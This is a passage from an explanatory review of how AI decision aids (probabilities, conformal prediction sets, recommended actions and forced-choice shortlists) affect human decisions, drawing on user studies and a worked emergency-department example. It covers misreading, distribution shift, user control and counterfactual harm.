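On easy images, prediction sets didn't help people more than a single label did. The model's top label was correct for every easy image, so a longer list could only distract people. On easy distorted images, people were right 89.6% of the time with the top label, 85.7% with the top ten and 79.5% with the prediction set.

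Hard images gave the opposite result, but only when the set was short. On hard undistorted images with shorter sets, accuracy was 74.2% with the set, 64.5% with the top ten and 55.6% with the top label, though the uncertainty ranges for the set and the top ten overlap. With longer sets, accuracy with the set was only 52.8%. The paper's text and table give different sizes for these sets, but the table's averages of 8 and 51 labels fit how the researchers sorted the images. Both groups of sets contained the right label for nine images out of ten, so accuracy dropped because people failed to find it. Images with longer sets may also be harder for people, which would lower accuracy whatever they were shown.

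The advantage over the top ten was clearest on images that were both hard and distorted:

| Hard, distorted images | No help | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter sets (average 30 labels): right label displayed | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Shorter sets: people's accuracy | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Longer sets (average 91 labels): right label displayed | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |
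| Longer sets: people's accuracy | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Distortion made the model less certain, so the conformal sets grew and usually still contained the right label, while the fixed lists of ten often left it out. The coverage guarantee did not apply here, because distorted images are not exchangeable with the clean ones used to set the threshold, so the sets might lose their coverage under other distortions. Each row of the table is also based on only ten images.

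Zhang and colleagues conclude that set size made little difference to accuracy on these images. Compared with no help, however, the shorter sets nearly doubled people's accuracy, while the longer sets did not improve it. People chose the right label slightly more often with the longer sets, but they could already label over half of those images correctly without help. So a set can be useless on images that are very hard for the model but not for people.

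Over all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the set. The small lead for sets depends on the mix of images, three-quarters of which were distorted by design. A hospital where nearly every scan is routine might do better with the top label. The top ten also came with probabilities that the sets lacked, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of the list. Zhang and colleagues think the probabilities may have helped people decide which labels to consider on easy images, which the study could have tested by adding probabilities to the sets.

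### Forced and free choice

Participants in both trials could reject the whole set and give another answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do better without that freedom. They recruited 2,751 people to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as cats, boats and clocks. One group could choose only from the set, while the other could also select "Other" and pick any category. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%.

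The group that had to choose from the set was more accurate at every set size worth using. This may seem odd, since free users can do everything that restricted users can, and can also recover when the set is wrong. But they can also leave a set that is right. Write s for the chance that a free user finds the right label when the set lacks it. Restriction pays off if

c × (r with forced choice − r with free choice) > (1 − c) × s.

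Suppose the sets have 95% coverage, and users who may choose outside the set find the right answer 40% of the time when the set lacks it. Forcing users to choose from the set then improves overall accuracy if it raises r, the rate at which they pick the right answer when the set contains it, by more than about two percentage points. With 80% coverage, it would need to raise r by more than ten points.

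To explain their result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted two kinds of answer in the free group. Correct answers when the set lacked the right label were consistently rarer than wrong answers when the set contained it. This fits the explanation above but does not isolate it, because some of those wrong answers were labels picked from within the set, a mistake restricted users also make. The direct comparison between the groups is stronger evidence.

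The task also suited restricting people to the set, because everything relevant was in the photograph, which both the model and the participants could see. A doctor who has seen a scan that the model lacks may be right in most of the cases where the set is wrong, which makes s much larger. If the scan shows a clot, forcing her to choose from {viral, bacterial} would cause the counterfactual harm that Noorani and colleagues designed their method to limit.

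### Tuning the size of the set to its users

When users must choose from the set, the best coverage target may be below 95%. A lower target makes the sets shorter, which can help users pick the right answer often enough to outweigh the lost coverage. The best target depends on how well users choose, which the developer can learn only by observing them.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 held-out photographs to build the sets, which gave them 120 possible thresholds to compare. Testing each one separately would take many answers, but their method needs far fewer because it uses each answer to evaluate many thresholds. It relies on the sets being nested, meaning that lowering the coverage only removes labels. It also assumes that a person who picks the right label from a set would still pick it from any smaller set that contains it, so someone who misses it in one set would also miss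 it in any larger set.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a dog. As coverage rises, the prediction set grows from {cat} to {cat, dog}, then {cat, dog, bear}, then a set of four labels. A user sees {cat, dog, bear}.

- If she answers "dog", she would also have been right with {cat, dog}. She would have been wrong with {cat}, which doesn't contain the answer. Only the set of four remains unknown.
- If she answers "bear", she would also have been wrong with the set of four, and with {cat}. Only {cat, dog} remains unknown.

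The algorithm starts with the middle threshold. Whether the answer is right or wrong, it settles the result for at least half of the candidates. The algorithm then tries the middle of those that remain, and about seven answers are enough to cover all 120. After each round, it drops any threshold whose estimated accuracy is clearly below another's, allowing for chance. With m thresholds and T answers, the guaranteed limit on the number of correct answers lost while searching grows with √(T × m × log T) for an ordinary search and √(T × log m × log T) for this one. For 120 thresholds, this algorithm's limit is about five times smaller, ignoring constants.

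The researchers had collected answers for every combination of photograph and set, so they could run the search on people's recorded choices. It found better thresholds than an earlier method based on a formula for how people choose. The researchers couldn't check the assumption about smaller sets directly, because someone who has seen a photograph with one set can't see it fresh with another. But when the set contained the right label, people were on average more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy images. When the researchers scrambled the recorded answers to break the assumption for every image, one version of the search still found a threshold that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

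Tuning only the threshold leaves the model's ranking of the labels unchanged, and a set of the model's most likely labels may not be the one that helps people choose best. If users confuse cats with dogs but never with boats, they can choose more easily from {cat, boat} than from {cat, dog}. De Toni and colleagues used this idea in a 2024 algorithm that builds each set step by step for the people who will use it. According to Noorani and colleagues, the algorithm improved human accuracy over standard conformal sets.

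### Shortlists of actions

An action set is a shortlist of actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested action sets in a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player extinguishes one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random from the others. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

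An AI trained on the game gives every burning tile a value, which estimates how well the rest of the game will go if the player extinguishes that tile now. The system rescales these values so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Apart from a small random boost, an action a with rescaled value q(a) goes on the shortlist if

q(a) ≥ 1 − ε.

The player must choose from a list of actions that depends on ε. At ε = 0, the list contains only the AI's top-ranked action, and at ε = 1, it contains every action.

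The same rule works for the emergency department if the expected losses replace the AI's values. With ε = 0.1 and no random boost, it gives these shortlists:

| Forecast | Send home | Antibiotics | Admit | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/26/4 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 | Admit |
| 70/30/0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | Antibiotics, send home |
| 50/20/30 | 0 | 0.21 | 1 | Admit |

The doctor gets a choice only for the 70/30/0 patients, for whom the two options differ by half a point of expected loss. Because the values already include the losses, the shortlist accounts for the 4% chance of a clot, which the prediction set {viral, bacterial} leaves out. The shortlist therefore depends, like a recommendation, on the advisor having the right losses.

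A drawback of the rescaling is that it ignores the size of the gap between the best and worst actions, which can be trivial at one step and enormous at another. An action with a value of 0.9 falls short of the best by a tenth of that gap, whatever its size. If one action is catastrophic, all the others may score close to 1 and the list will be long, even if some of them are much worse than the best.

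Straitouri and colleagues use the random boost to tune ε. The boost makes the chance of each shortlist change gradually with ε, so the results at one setting help predict those at nearby settings. Their algorithm tries the middle of each half of the range from 0 to 1, discards the intervals with clearly worse results, splits the rest in half and repeats. They prove that it approaches the best setting as people play more games. Their theoretical limit on how fast results can change with ε is far too loose to be useful in this game, so they ran the search with a much smaller value.

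In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten games with various values of ε. At the best setting, around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI alone, measured by tiles lost to fire. The AI alone therefore beat unaided players by about 28%, so most of the improvement came from the AI, and the players' choices added a little.

Even the small gain over the AI is notable, because in many of the studies described so far, people with advice did worse than the advisor. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the best setting after comparing many, which tends to make it look better than it is. Straitouri and colleagues point out that a well-tuned system can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, since the tuning can also choose ε = 1 or ε = 0. This is true only if the tuning finds the best setting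 and users keep choosing as they did during the search.

No group in the experiment received the AI's top-ranked action as optional advice, or a shortlist with the freedom to choose other actions. The results therefore support restricting people to a tuned shortlist over giving them no help, but they don't show that the restriction was necessary. The game was also a toy problem played by people who were not firefighters.

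### Several people, one set

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends forced choice to a team. The method uses the prediction set to decide whose opinions to count in each case. It first drops every expert whose unaided answer is outside the set. For the rest, it uses a record of how often each expert gives each label in cases where the correct label is known.

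Suppose the set is {cat, dog}. When the photograph shows a dog, one expert says "dog" 80% of the time and "cat" 10%. If she can choose only between these two labels, she says "dog" 89% of the time, or odds of 8 to 1. A colleague says "dog" and "cat" equally often when shown a dog, so his odds are even and his answer is no evidence for a dog. The method multiplies the experts' odds for each label in the set and provisionally accepts the label with the highest product. It then keeps only the experts whose odds for that label are better than even. Those experts choose again from the set, and a majority vote typically decides the answer.

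Paat and Shen tested this on existing labels that people had given to two sets of photographs. The teams they selected did better than random teams and teams chosen to favour the majority's answer. This was a simulation, because the people who labelled the photographs hadn't seen conformal sets, and a formula predicted how each would have chosen from one. The method also assumes that experts' mistakes are independent. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistake, and multiplying their odds would then count one piece of evidence twice. A hospital would also need every expert's unaided answer and track record to use the method, and the extra accuracy may not justify collecting them.

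### Sets against probabilities when mistakes differ

The labelling trials counted every wrong answer equally, so the best response to a forecast was to choose the most likely label, and an outcome with a 4% chance hardly mattered. The arguments for probabilities and for worst-case rules both depend on unequal losses, so these trials can't show which is better. Hullman and colleagues also noted that there was no clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

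A suitable trial could use a task like the emergency department example, use the same model for every format, and pay participants according to their losses. The result would depend on which mistakes people make. People who do the sums correctly will do better with the probabilities than with ordinary 95% sets. People who treat a 4% probability as zero and choose the best action for the remaining possibilities have an average loss of 27.7 with the probabilities. People who apply the worst-case rule to the set do better, at 24.7, but people who send patients home because they think the set rules out a clot do no better, at 27.9. The trial would show how common each of these habits is, which theory cannot predict.

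The experiment should also give different participants different losses. If a missed clot becomes twice as bad, people who apply the worst-case rule to the set {viral, bacterial} will lose much more, while people who use the probabilities well will lose no more than before. If a missed clot is instead only a fifth as bad, people with the probabilities should switch to antibiotics for patients with a 4% chance of a clot. Observing whether participants make that switch would directly test the claim that one forecast can serve users with different values.

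Another group could see sets with a separate threshold for clots. With the original losses, applying the worst-case rule to these sets works as well as the best use of the probabilities, and it requires no multiplication. If this group did best, the problem with ordinary sets would be which outcomes they leave out, and designers could fix that without asking users to handle probabilities. If people who saw the probabilities did as well, there would be little reason to build a special set for each kind of user.

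## What happens when advice is misread or wrong

A doctor who treats a 4% chance of a clot as zero sends the patient home, and so does a doctor who trusts a model that wrongly reports 0%. In both cases, the expected loss from sending the patient home is 47.8, compared with 28.3 for admission. A clearer message might prevent the first mistake, but preventing the second requires a better model. The formats differ in how easily people misread them and in how much they help people notice the advisor's errors.

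### Misread probabilities

If the doctor leaves the clot out of her calculation, sending the patient home seems to have an expected loss of 0.26 × 30 = 7.8, compared with 8.3 for antibiotics and 27.5 for admission, so she sends the patient home.

Rounding a small probability to zero often does little harm. If the chance of a clot were 1%, with the two infections in the same proportions as before, antibiotics would be the best choice, with an expected loss of 16.6. Sending the patient home would be only 1.5 points worse. Rounding becomes dangerous when the unlikely outcome would cause a very large loss. An advisor needs the losses to identify which small probabilities call for a warning. With them, it can warn the doctor that the 4% chance of a clot accounts for most of the expected loss from sending the patient home.

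People can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. The standard meaning is that it rains on about three in ten days with such a forecast. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time, which would mean that rain was certain.

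A patient who hears "70% viral, 26% bacterial" could similarly think the infection is part viral and part bacterial, so antibiotics are sure to help. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, and patients seemed more at ease when he put it that way. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose stating the reference class, the group of cases that the percentage describes.

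It is less clear whether such misreadings change decisions. People who understood the rain forecast said they would take an umbrella at a 55.9% chance of rain on average, compared with 53.5% for those who thought the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain and 50.6% for those who thought it meant how much of the area would get rain.

People may also have been less confused than the survey suggested. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) argues that people avoided the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow", partly because it was hard to understand. When the correct answer referred instead to a set of forecasts for tomorrow, 67% of those who picked a listed meaning chose it, compared with 53% in an earlier survey. The new survey had only 114 participants, and about a quarter still answered another question as if rain were certain.

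Stating the chance that an event won't happen, as well as the chance that it will, may help. A University of Washington press release describes an experiment in which students made significantly fewer errors when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. Giving both probabilities also made language models' advice less sensitive to wording.

Combining a probability with new evidence is harder than reading one. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a randomised trial with 874 doctors. An imaginary patient had a 50% chance of an invented disease and then tested positive. The test is positive for 60% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients with the same initial 50% chance, 300 with the disease and 50 without it would test positive, so the probability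 of disease after a positive test is 300/350, or 86%. All the doctors saw the test's accuracy in words, and three of the four groups also saw a diagram.

| Display | Gave the right probability | Chose to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Scales joined by a straight line | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Curve for reading off the new probability | 39.9% | 65.1% |
| Tree with numbers of patients | 35.3% | 64.3% |

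Doctors who saw the curve had 1.49 times the odds of choosing treatment compared with those who saw only words (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.16). This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the probability each doctor had estimated, which suggests the curve affected treatment by changing the estimates. The tree's effect on treatment was similar in size but could be due to chance.

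Even with the best display, 60% of the doctors failed to give the right probability. In the tree group, 84% correctly identified the 300 patients with the disease and a positive test, but most did not then calculate the correct probability of 86%. The disease was imaginary and the doctors were volunteers, so the figures may not hold in practice. They also don't show that doctors would misread a forecast that already accounts for the test result. An advisor that knows the result can report 86% itself. The difficulty arises when only the doctor has the new evidence, which is when probabilities are supposed to be most useful.

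A correctly understood forecast may still not change decisions. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 cancer specialists to estimate how long three hypothetical patients would live, before and after seeing a prediction. A range in months raised the share of accurate estimates by 27.4 percentage points. Telling the specialists only how the patient compared with their other patients raised it by 2.0 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the larger increase may come from copying, because the researchers centred the ranges on the same figures they used to judge accuracy.

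The predictions barely changed how often the specialists recommended palliative care or a conversation about future care. This may be reasonable, because guidelines recommend both for patients with advanced cancer. If a doctor would refer a patient expected to live either 12 or 20 months, a prediction that moves her estimate from one to the other gives her no reason to change her recommendation.

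### Misread sets

A doctor may wrongly assume that a prediction set's 95% average coverage is guaranteed for each patient. Hullman and colleagues found that even some research papers describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized". In the following invented example, coverage is poor for the oldest patients, which the average doesn't show.

| Patients | Number | Sets containing the true illness | Coverage |
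|---|---|---|---|
| Under 85 | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| 85 and over | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The older patients are a tenth of the total but account for 30 of the 50 misses. Suppose they all get the set {viral, bacterial} and every missed diagnosis is a clot. A doctor who follows the worst-case rule gives them antibiotics and believes that the loss will exceed 10 points for only 5% of them. The loss actually exceeds 10 points for 30%, and the expected loss is about 245 points, compared with less than 30 for admitting them.

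The advisor's guarantee holds, but the doctor has misunderstood it. Reporting or guaranteeing coverage for each group would help, but only for the groups someone thought to check.

Another mistake is to treat everything in the set as equally likely and everything outside it as impossible. A doctor who reads {viral, bacterial} this way ignores the clot, as does the doctor who rounds 4% to zero. The doctor given the set has even less reason to reconsider, because the clot isn't listed.

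Adding the clot to the set solves this problem, but a user who treats all three illnesses as equally likely will now put the chance of a clot at 33%, about eight times too high. With that estimate, the doctor correctly admits the patient, but the radiology manager holds a scanner slot and loses 10 points, when not holding one would lose her only 4 on average. Listing the outcomes in order of likelihood, and marking those included because they are dangerous, would make both mistakes less likely.

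Some users may make the opposite error. Hullman and colleagues suggest that people in the photograph-labelling study also considered labels outside the set that resembled those in it. This could help a doctor identify an infection that the set omitted if it resembles a listed one, but it is unlikely to make her think of a clot.

### Wrong recommendations

A recommendation is harder to misread, though a doctor may mistake it for a diagnosis. If she concludes from "admit" that the patient has a clot, she may start drugs that raise the risk of bleeding in someone who almost certainly has an infection.

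The more serious danger is that people follow wrong recommendations. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found thirteen studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often made diagnoses worse, though in some studies experts were less likely to follow it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tutoring decisions. When the AI suggested a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% and people recruited online 75.5% of the time. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

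Wording can affect how readily people follow bad advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim.

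One group of participants received no AI advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased language model or a biased one that was much more likely to suggest the police for African-American or Muslim men. Some received the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others received it as a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model's output favoured medical help, participants in the instruction groups saw a recommendation for it, and those in the flag groups saw no flag.

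The two versions therefore contain the same information, and a perfect user would respond to both in the same way, but the participants responded differently. The table shows the odds of calling the police for one group of men relative to another, where 1 means no difference.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American against white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
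| Clinicians, Muslim men against men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American against white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men against men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only biased instructions had a statistically significant effect. When the biased model told participants to call the police, the odds that they did so were 2.82 times as high for clinicians and 3.82 times as high for non-experts. Biased flags had no detectable effect on either group.

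This is partly because people paid less attention to flags in general. With the unbiased model, an instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For non-experts, the flag had no clear effect even when the model was unbiased. A descriptive format may therefore reduce both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. The experiment can't settle this because it measured disparities between groups of men, not whether each decision was right.

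The evidence for the flags is also weaker in some comparisons. Among clinicians, the confidence intervals for African-American men overlap widely (1.06 to 2.25 with instructions, 0.76 to 1.65 with flags). The difference in how often people followed the biased model is much clearer. But that model also suggested calling the police more often overall, so Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have ignored its flags because there were too many. They also warn that stating race and religion openly may have masked biases that a name or a voice would have triggered.

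There seems to be no direct replication. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) found that framing had no significant effect on how often hiring managers agreed with an AI's recommendations, but it tested attribute framing (describing the same fact in positive or negative terms) rather than the difference between an instruction and a description. The managers also had details of each candidate's education and work experience, which may have made them rely less on the AI.

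Another possible remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong, which *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports reduces the bias they acquire from it. Explanations are less dependable. In one of the visual-puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. Experience may not help either, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The physicians in the sepsis experiment often improved on poor advice by choosing a neighbouring treatment, but someone choosing between the police and medical help has no neighbouring option to pick.

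### Unfamiliar cases

An advisor can also become wrong when its patients change. Suppose a new medicine makes clots three times as common relative to infections, while patients with each illness look the same as before. The model still outputs 70/26/4, but the true chance of a clot for these patients is now 11.1%. If clots instead become a third as common, the true chance is 1.4%. The table shows the expected loss for a doctor who follows the old recommendation and for one who applies the worst-case rule to the old set, {viral, bacterial}.

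| Clots compared with before | True chance of a clot | Best action | Loss with "admit" | Loss with the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third as common | 1.4% | Antibiotics | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| Unchanged | 4% | Admit | 28.3 | 40.3 |
| Three times as common | 11.1% | Admit | 27.7 | 96.6 |

A doctor who trusts the old probabilities also admits the patient in every row, so having the probabilities is not enough to protect her. But if she knows how the rate of clots has changed, she can correct them with Bayes' rule, as she would for a sign that the model did not take into account. She can't make this correction from the set or the recommendation alone.

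Probabilities also make the change easier for the hospital to detect. If clots triple, about 11 of every 100 patients with a 4% forecast will have one, instead of 4. Checking the prediction sets would not reveal this, because coverage across the whole department would still be 95.8%. If clots become rarer, checking the recommendations may not reveal the change either. About 4.6% of the patients the advisor recommends admitting would have a clot, still above the 2.5% line, even though most of those patients would be better off with antibiotics.

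An illness that isn't on the model's list is harder to detect. The model must still divide 100% among the illnesses it knows, so a patient with an unlisted illness could get the same 70/26/4 forecast, prediction set and recommendation as an ordinary patient.

An unfamiliar case sometimes makes the model less certain, so its probabilities spread out and the set may grow, as it did for the distorted photographs. But the probabilities don't always spread out, and when they do, the set can shrink instead. With the 20% threshold used in the emergency department, a model that assigns 20% to each of five illnesses returns all five. If it assigns equal probabilities to six, each gets 16.7% and the set is empty. An empty set is a useful warning if the doctor knows what it means. A recommendation gives no warning unless the advisor can decline to make one.

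The formal guarantees also no longer hold in these cases, because decision calibration, coverage and the optimality of best response all assume that new patients resemble earlier ones. Recommendations share this weakness because they are based on forecasts.

Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to repair prediction sets. If developers know how the patients have changed, they can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Otherwise, they can adjust the threshold after each error, as in the online version of the joint sets described earlier. The second method can't protect the patients whose misses prompt the adjustments, and it requires the hospital to learn the outcomes.

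Several rounds of exchange give the doctor a chance to say that something looks wrong. However, an advisor that has learned what one doctor's replies usually mean may misinterpret a colleague who takes over her shift. If the advisor keeps learning, conversation calibration still guarantees good long-run averages, but it doesn't guarantee good advice for the colleague's first patients.

Organisations often keep a person in charge partly because she might notice when circumstances change. Hullman and colleagues consider it an open question how well people do this. The trial with distorted photographs offers limited reassurance, because participants could see the blur and snow, whereas a doctor can't see that a model was trained on a different kind of patient unless someone tells her.

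| Format | Failure | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | User treats a small chance as zero | Ignores a rare disaster | Show how much the small chance adds to the expected loss |
| Probabilities | User mistakes what the percentage refers to | Takes an uncertain event as certain | State the reference class and the chance of the opposite outcome |
| Probabilities | User combines new evidence wrongly | Acts on the wrong probability | Add the evidence to the model, or provide a chart for updating |
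| Probabilities | Advisor's forecast no longer matches the outcomes | Trusting users choose badly | Compare forecasts with outcomes; correct for known changes |
| Prediction set | User takes average coverage as a promise about one patient | Too much confidence in groups with poor coverage | Report or guarantee coverage for each group |
| Prediction set | User treats members as equally likely and other outcomes as impossible | Overreacts to unlikely members and ignores outcomes left out | Rank the members; include dangerous outcomes and mark them |
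| Prediction set | Advisor's new cases differ from those used to set the threshold | Coverage guarantee lapses | Reweight past cases or adjust the threshold after errors |
| Recommended action | User follows wrong advice without checking it | Repeats the advisor's errors and biases | Describe the risk instead of giving an instruction; warn about the error rate |
| Recommended action | Advisor uses an outdated forecast or the wrong losses | Wrong action with no visible sign of the cause | Show the probabilities and losses; let the advisor decline to recommend |
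| Several rounds | Advisor misinterprets an unfamiliar user's replies | Revises its advice in the wrong direction | Ask for the reason behind a reply; relearn for each user |

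## How much control the user keeps

A doctor can correct a wrong forecast or a bad recommendation only if she still has some control over the decision, and having the final say may not be enough. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people work with language models, argues that users do not control what an AI does just by deciding whether to use its output. The paper examines whether users can still change an earlier direction and keep authority over how the AI carries out the work.

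Advice can reduce a user's control in three ways. It can build in a value judgment about how much each mistake matters, instead of leaving that to her. It can keep her from choosing some actions or considering some outcomes. It can also come in a form that is harder to check and refuse.

An output format can protect one kind of control and not the others. A doctor advised to admit a patient can refuse, but the advice is based on the department's losses rather than her own. If she must choose a diagnosis from {viral, bacterial}, she can apply her own losses to those two illnesses, but she can't diagnose a clot. If she receives the full probabilities, she can apply her own losses to every action, but she can't tell from them whether the advisor has withheld something.

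| Format | Whose values set the trade-off | Options left open | Checking and refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The user's | Every action | She can see how close the decision is and compare forecasts with outcomes |
| Prediction set, free choice | The user's, except that the designer usually picks the coverage | Every action, though she may forget outcomes outside the set | She can notice a missing outcome but not how likely the advisor thinks it is |
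| Prediction set, forced choice | As above | Only outcomes in the set | She can't refuse the set |
| Recommended action | The advisor's | Every action, though she may consider only one | She can refuse, but has little to check |
| Action set, forced choice | Mostly the advisor's | Only the listed actions | She can't refuse the list |
| Several rounds | The user's if they exchange probabilities; a shared table of losses if they exchange actions | Every action | She can object and see whether the advice changes |

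Setting the coverage target involves a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical choice. When the hospital lowered the target for its tailored sets from 95% to 92%, the clot disappeared from every patient's set, and a doctor who saw only the sets would not know that anyone had made that choice.

The doctor's values may also be the wrong ones to use, because the patient bears most of the loss. Probabilities leave the trade-off to the doctor, so the decision reflects the patient's values only if the doctor asks about them.

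### Counterfactual harm

Forced choice gives the user the least freedom. In the experiment with noisy photographs, it made people more accurate on average, but some may have answered wrongly because the set left out the correct label, which they would have chosen on their own. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). Noorani and colleagues use the same term when an advisor deletes a true outcome from the user's own list. In forced choice, the user hasn't made a list, so the comparison is with the answer she would have given alone.

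Write Y for the true outcome, A for the answer she would give alone and A_C for the answer she would give if she had to choose from the set C. The rate of counterfactual harm is

H = Pr[A = Y and A_C ≠ Y].

Nobody can observe this directly, because the same person can't judge the same case for the first time twice. To estimate it, Straitouri and colleagues rely on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption from the search for the best set size that a person who finds the right answer in one set would also find it in any smaller set containing it. Working alone is the same as choosing from the full list, so someone who is right alone can go wrong only if the set omits the truth. The harm is then

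H = Pr[A = Y and Y is not in C].

A hospital can estimate this from doctors' unaided diagnoses before anyone uses the system. An earlier definition, by Richens and colleagues, depends on the decisions people make with the system, so the hospital would have to deploy it and risk harming patients to measure the harm.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases with a doctor's unaided diagnosis, the true illness and the set that the system would have shown:

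| | Set contains the truth | Set omits the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 750 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 200 | 40 |

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, forced choice would harm 10 patients in 1,000. But no experiment can rule out cases that violate this assumption. For example, a doctor who would have diagnosed a clot by herself might see {bacterial, clot}, take the list as a sign that the advisor favours an infection, and change her mind.

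Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, which researchers can test by randomly varying the size of the sets. It requires only that, for cases of the same kind, people are right at least as often with a smaller set that contains the truth. In the example, the set contains the truth in 950 cases, and the doctor alone would be wrong in 200 of them. The assumption implies that the doctor would also be wrong in at most 200 of them with the set. In the worst case, those would be 200 cases that the doctor would have got right alone, so the harm could be anywhere from 10 to 210 patients in 1,000.

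That upper limit is very loose. For a set that lists every illness, the limit is 240 patients harmed in 1,000, although such a set changes nothing. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their limits is often large.

### Capping the harm

Longer sets omit the truth less often, so under counterfactual monotonicity a designer can reduce the harm by lengthening them. Straitouri and colleagues turn this into a guarantee with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of the rate at which sets miss the truth. Suppose that in k of n past cases, the doctor was right alone and the set omitted the truth. The method accepts any threshold for which

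(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest rate of harm the hospital will tolerate. The extra 1 allows for the new patient. With 1,000 past cases and a 1% cap, k can be at most 9. The sets in the example harm 10, so the designer has to lengthen them slightly.

Under the weaker assumption, the designer must also limit the cases in which the doctor is wrong when working alone and the set contains the truth. These cases become more common as the sets get longer, so there may be no length that satisfies a strict cap.

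Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 photographs with added noise, which 145 people had already labelled without help. At one noise level, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the five image classifiers' accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 84.6%. Every system caused some harm unless its sets listed all 16 categories, and the systems that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% cap on harm. The results assume counterfactual monotonicity.

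In this test, the researchers used a statistical model to simulate how people would choose from the sets. They found the same trade-off when they used people's recorded choices from the forced-choice experiment.

One reply is that caps on harm sacrifice people whom the restriction would have helped. Suppose the doctor in the example is right in 850 cases when she has to choose from the set and in 760 when she decides alone. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the restriction harms 10 patients and helps 100. A hospital that rejects the restriction protects the 10 patients it would harm, but the other 100 lose its benefit. Results from the forest-fire game run by Straitouri and colleagues support this reply.

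That calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez list as a limitation of their definition. In the emergency department, the set {viral, bacterial} omits the true diagnosis for 1.6% of patients, all of whom have a clot. Suppose the doctor would recognise half of these clots herself. Forcing her to choose from the set would then harm 0.8% of patients, which is within a 1% cap. But each of them would get antibiotics instead of admission, which raises the loss by 780 points per harmed patient and the department's average loss by 6.2 points. The set is worth only 3.2 points to a doctor with no information of her own.

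A cap on average harm can also hide differences in harm between groups of patients. A hospital might do better to let doctors choose an option outside the prediction set when they have information the model lacks, and to record the reason. The restriction would then apply only when the doctor has nothing to add, though people may be poor judges of this.

### Forecasts from an advisor with its own aims

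So far we have assumed that the advisor is designed to help users make good decisions, but the forecasts might come from a company that profits more from some decisions than others. Users can still apply their own losses to those forecasts, and a hospital can check whether they are calibrated, but these steps don't fully protect users.

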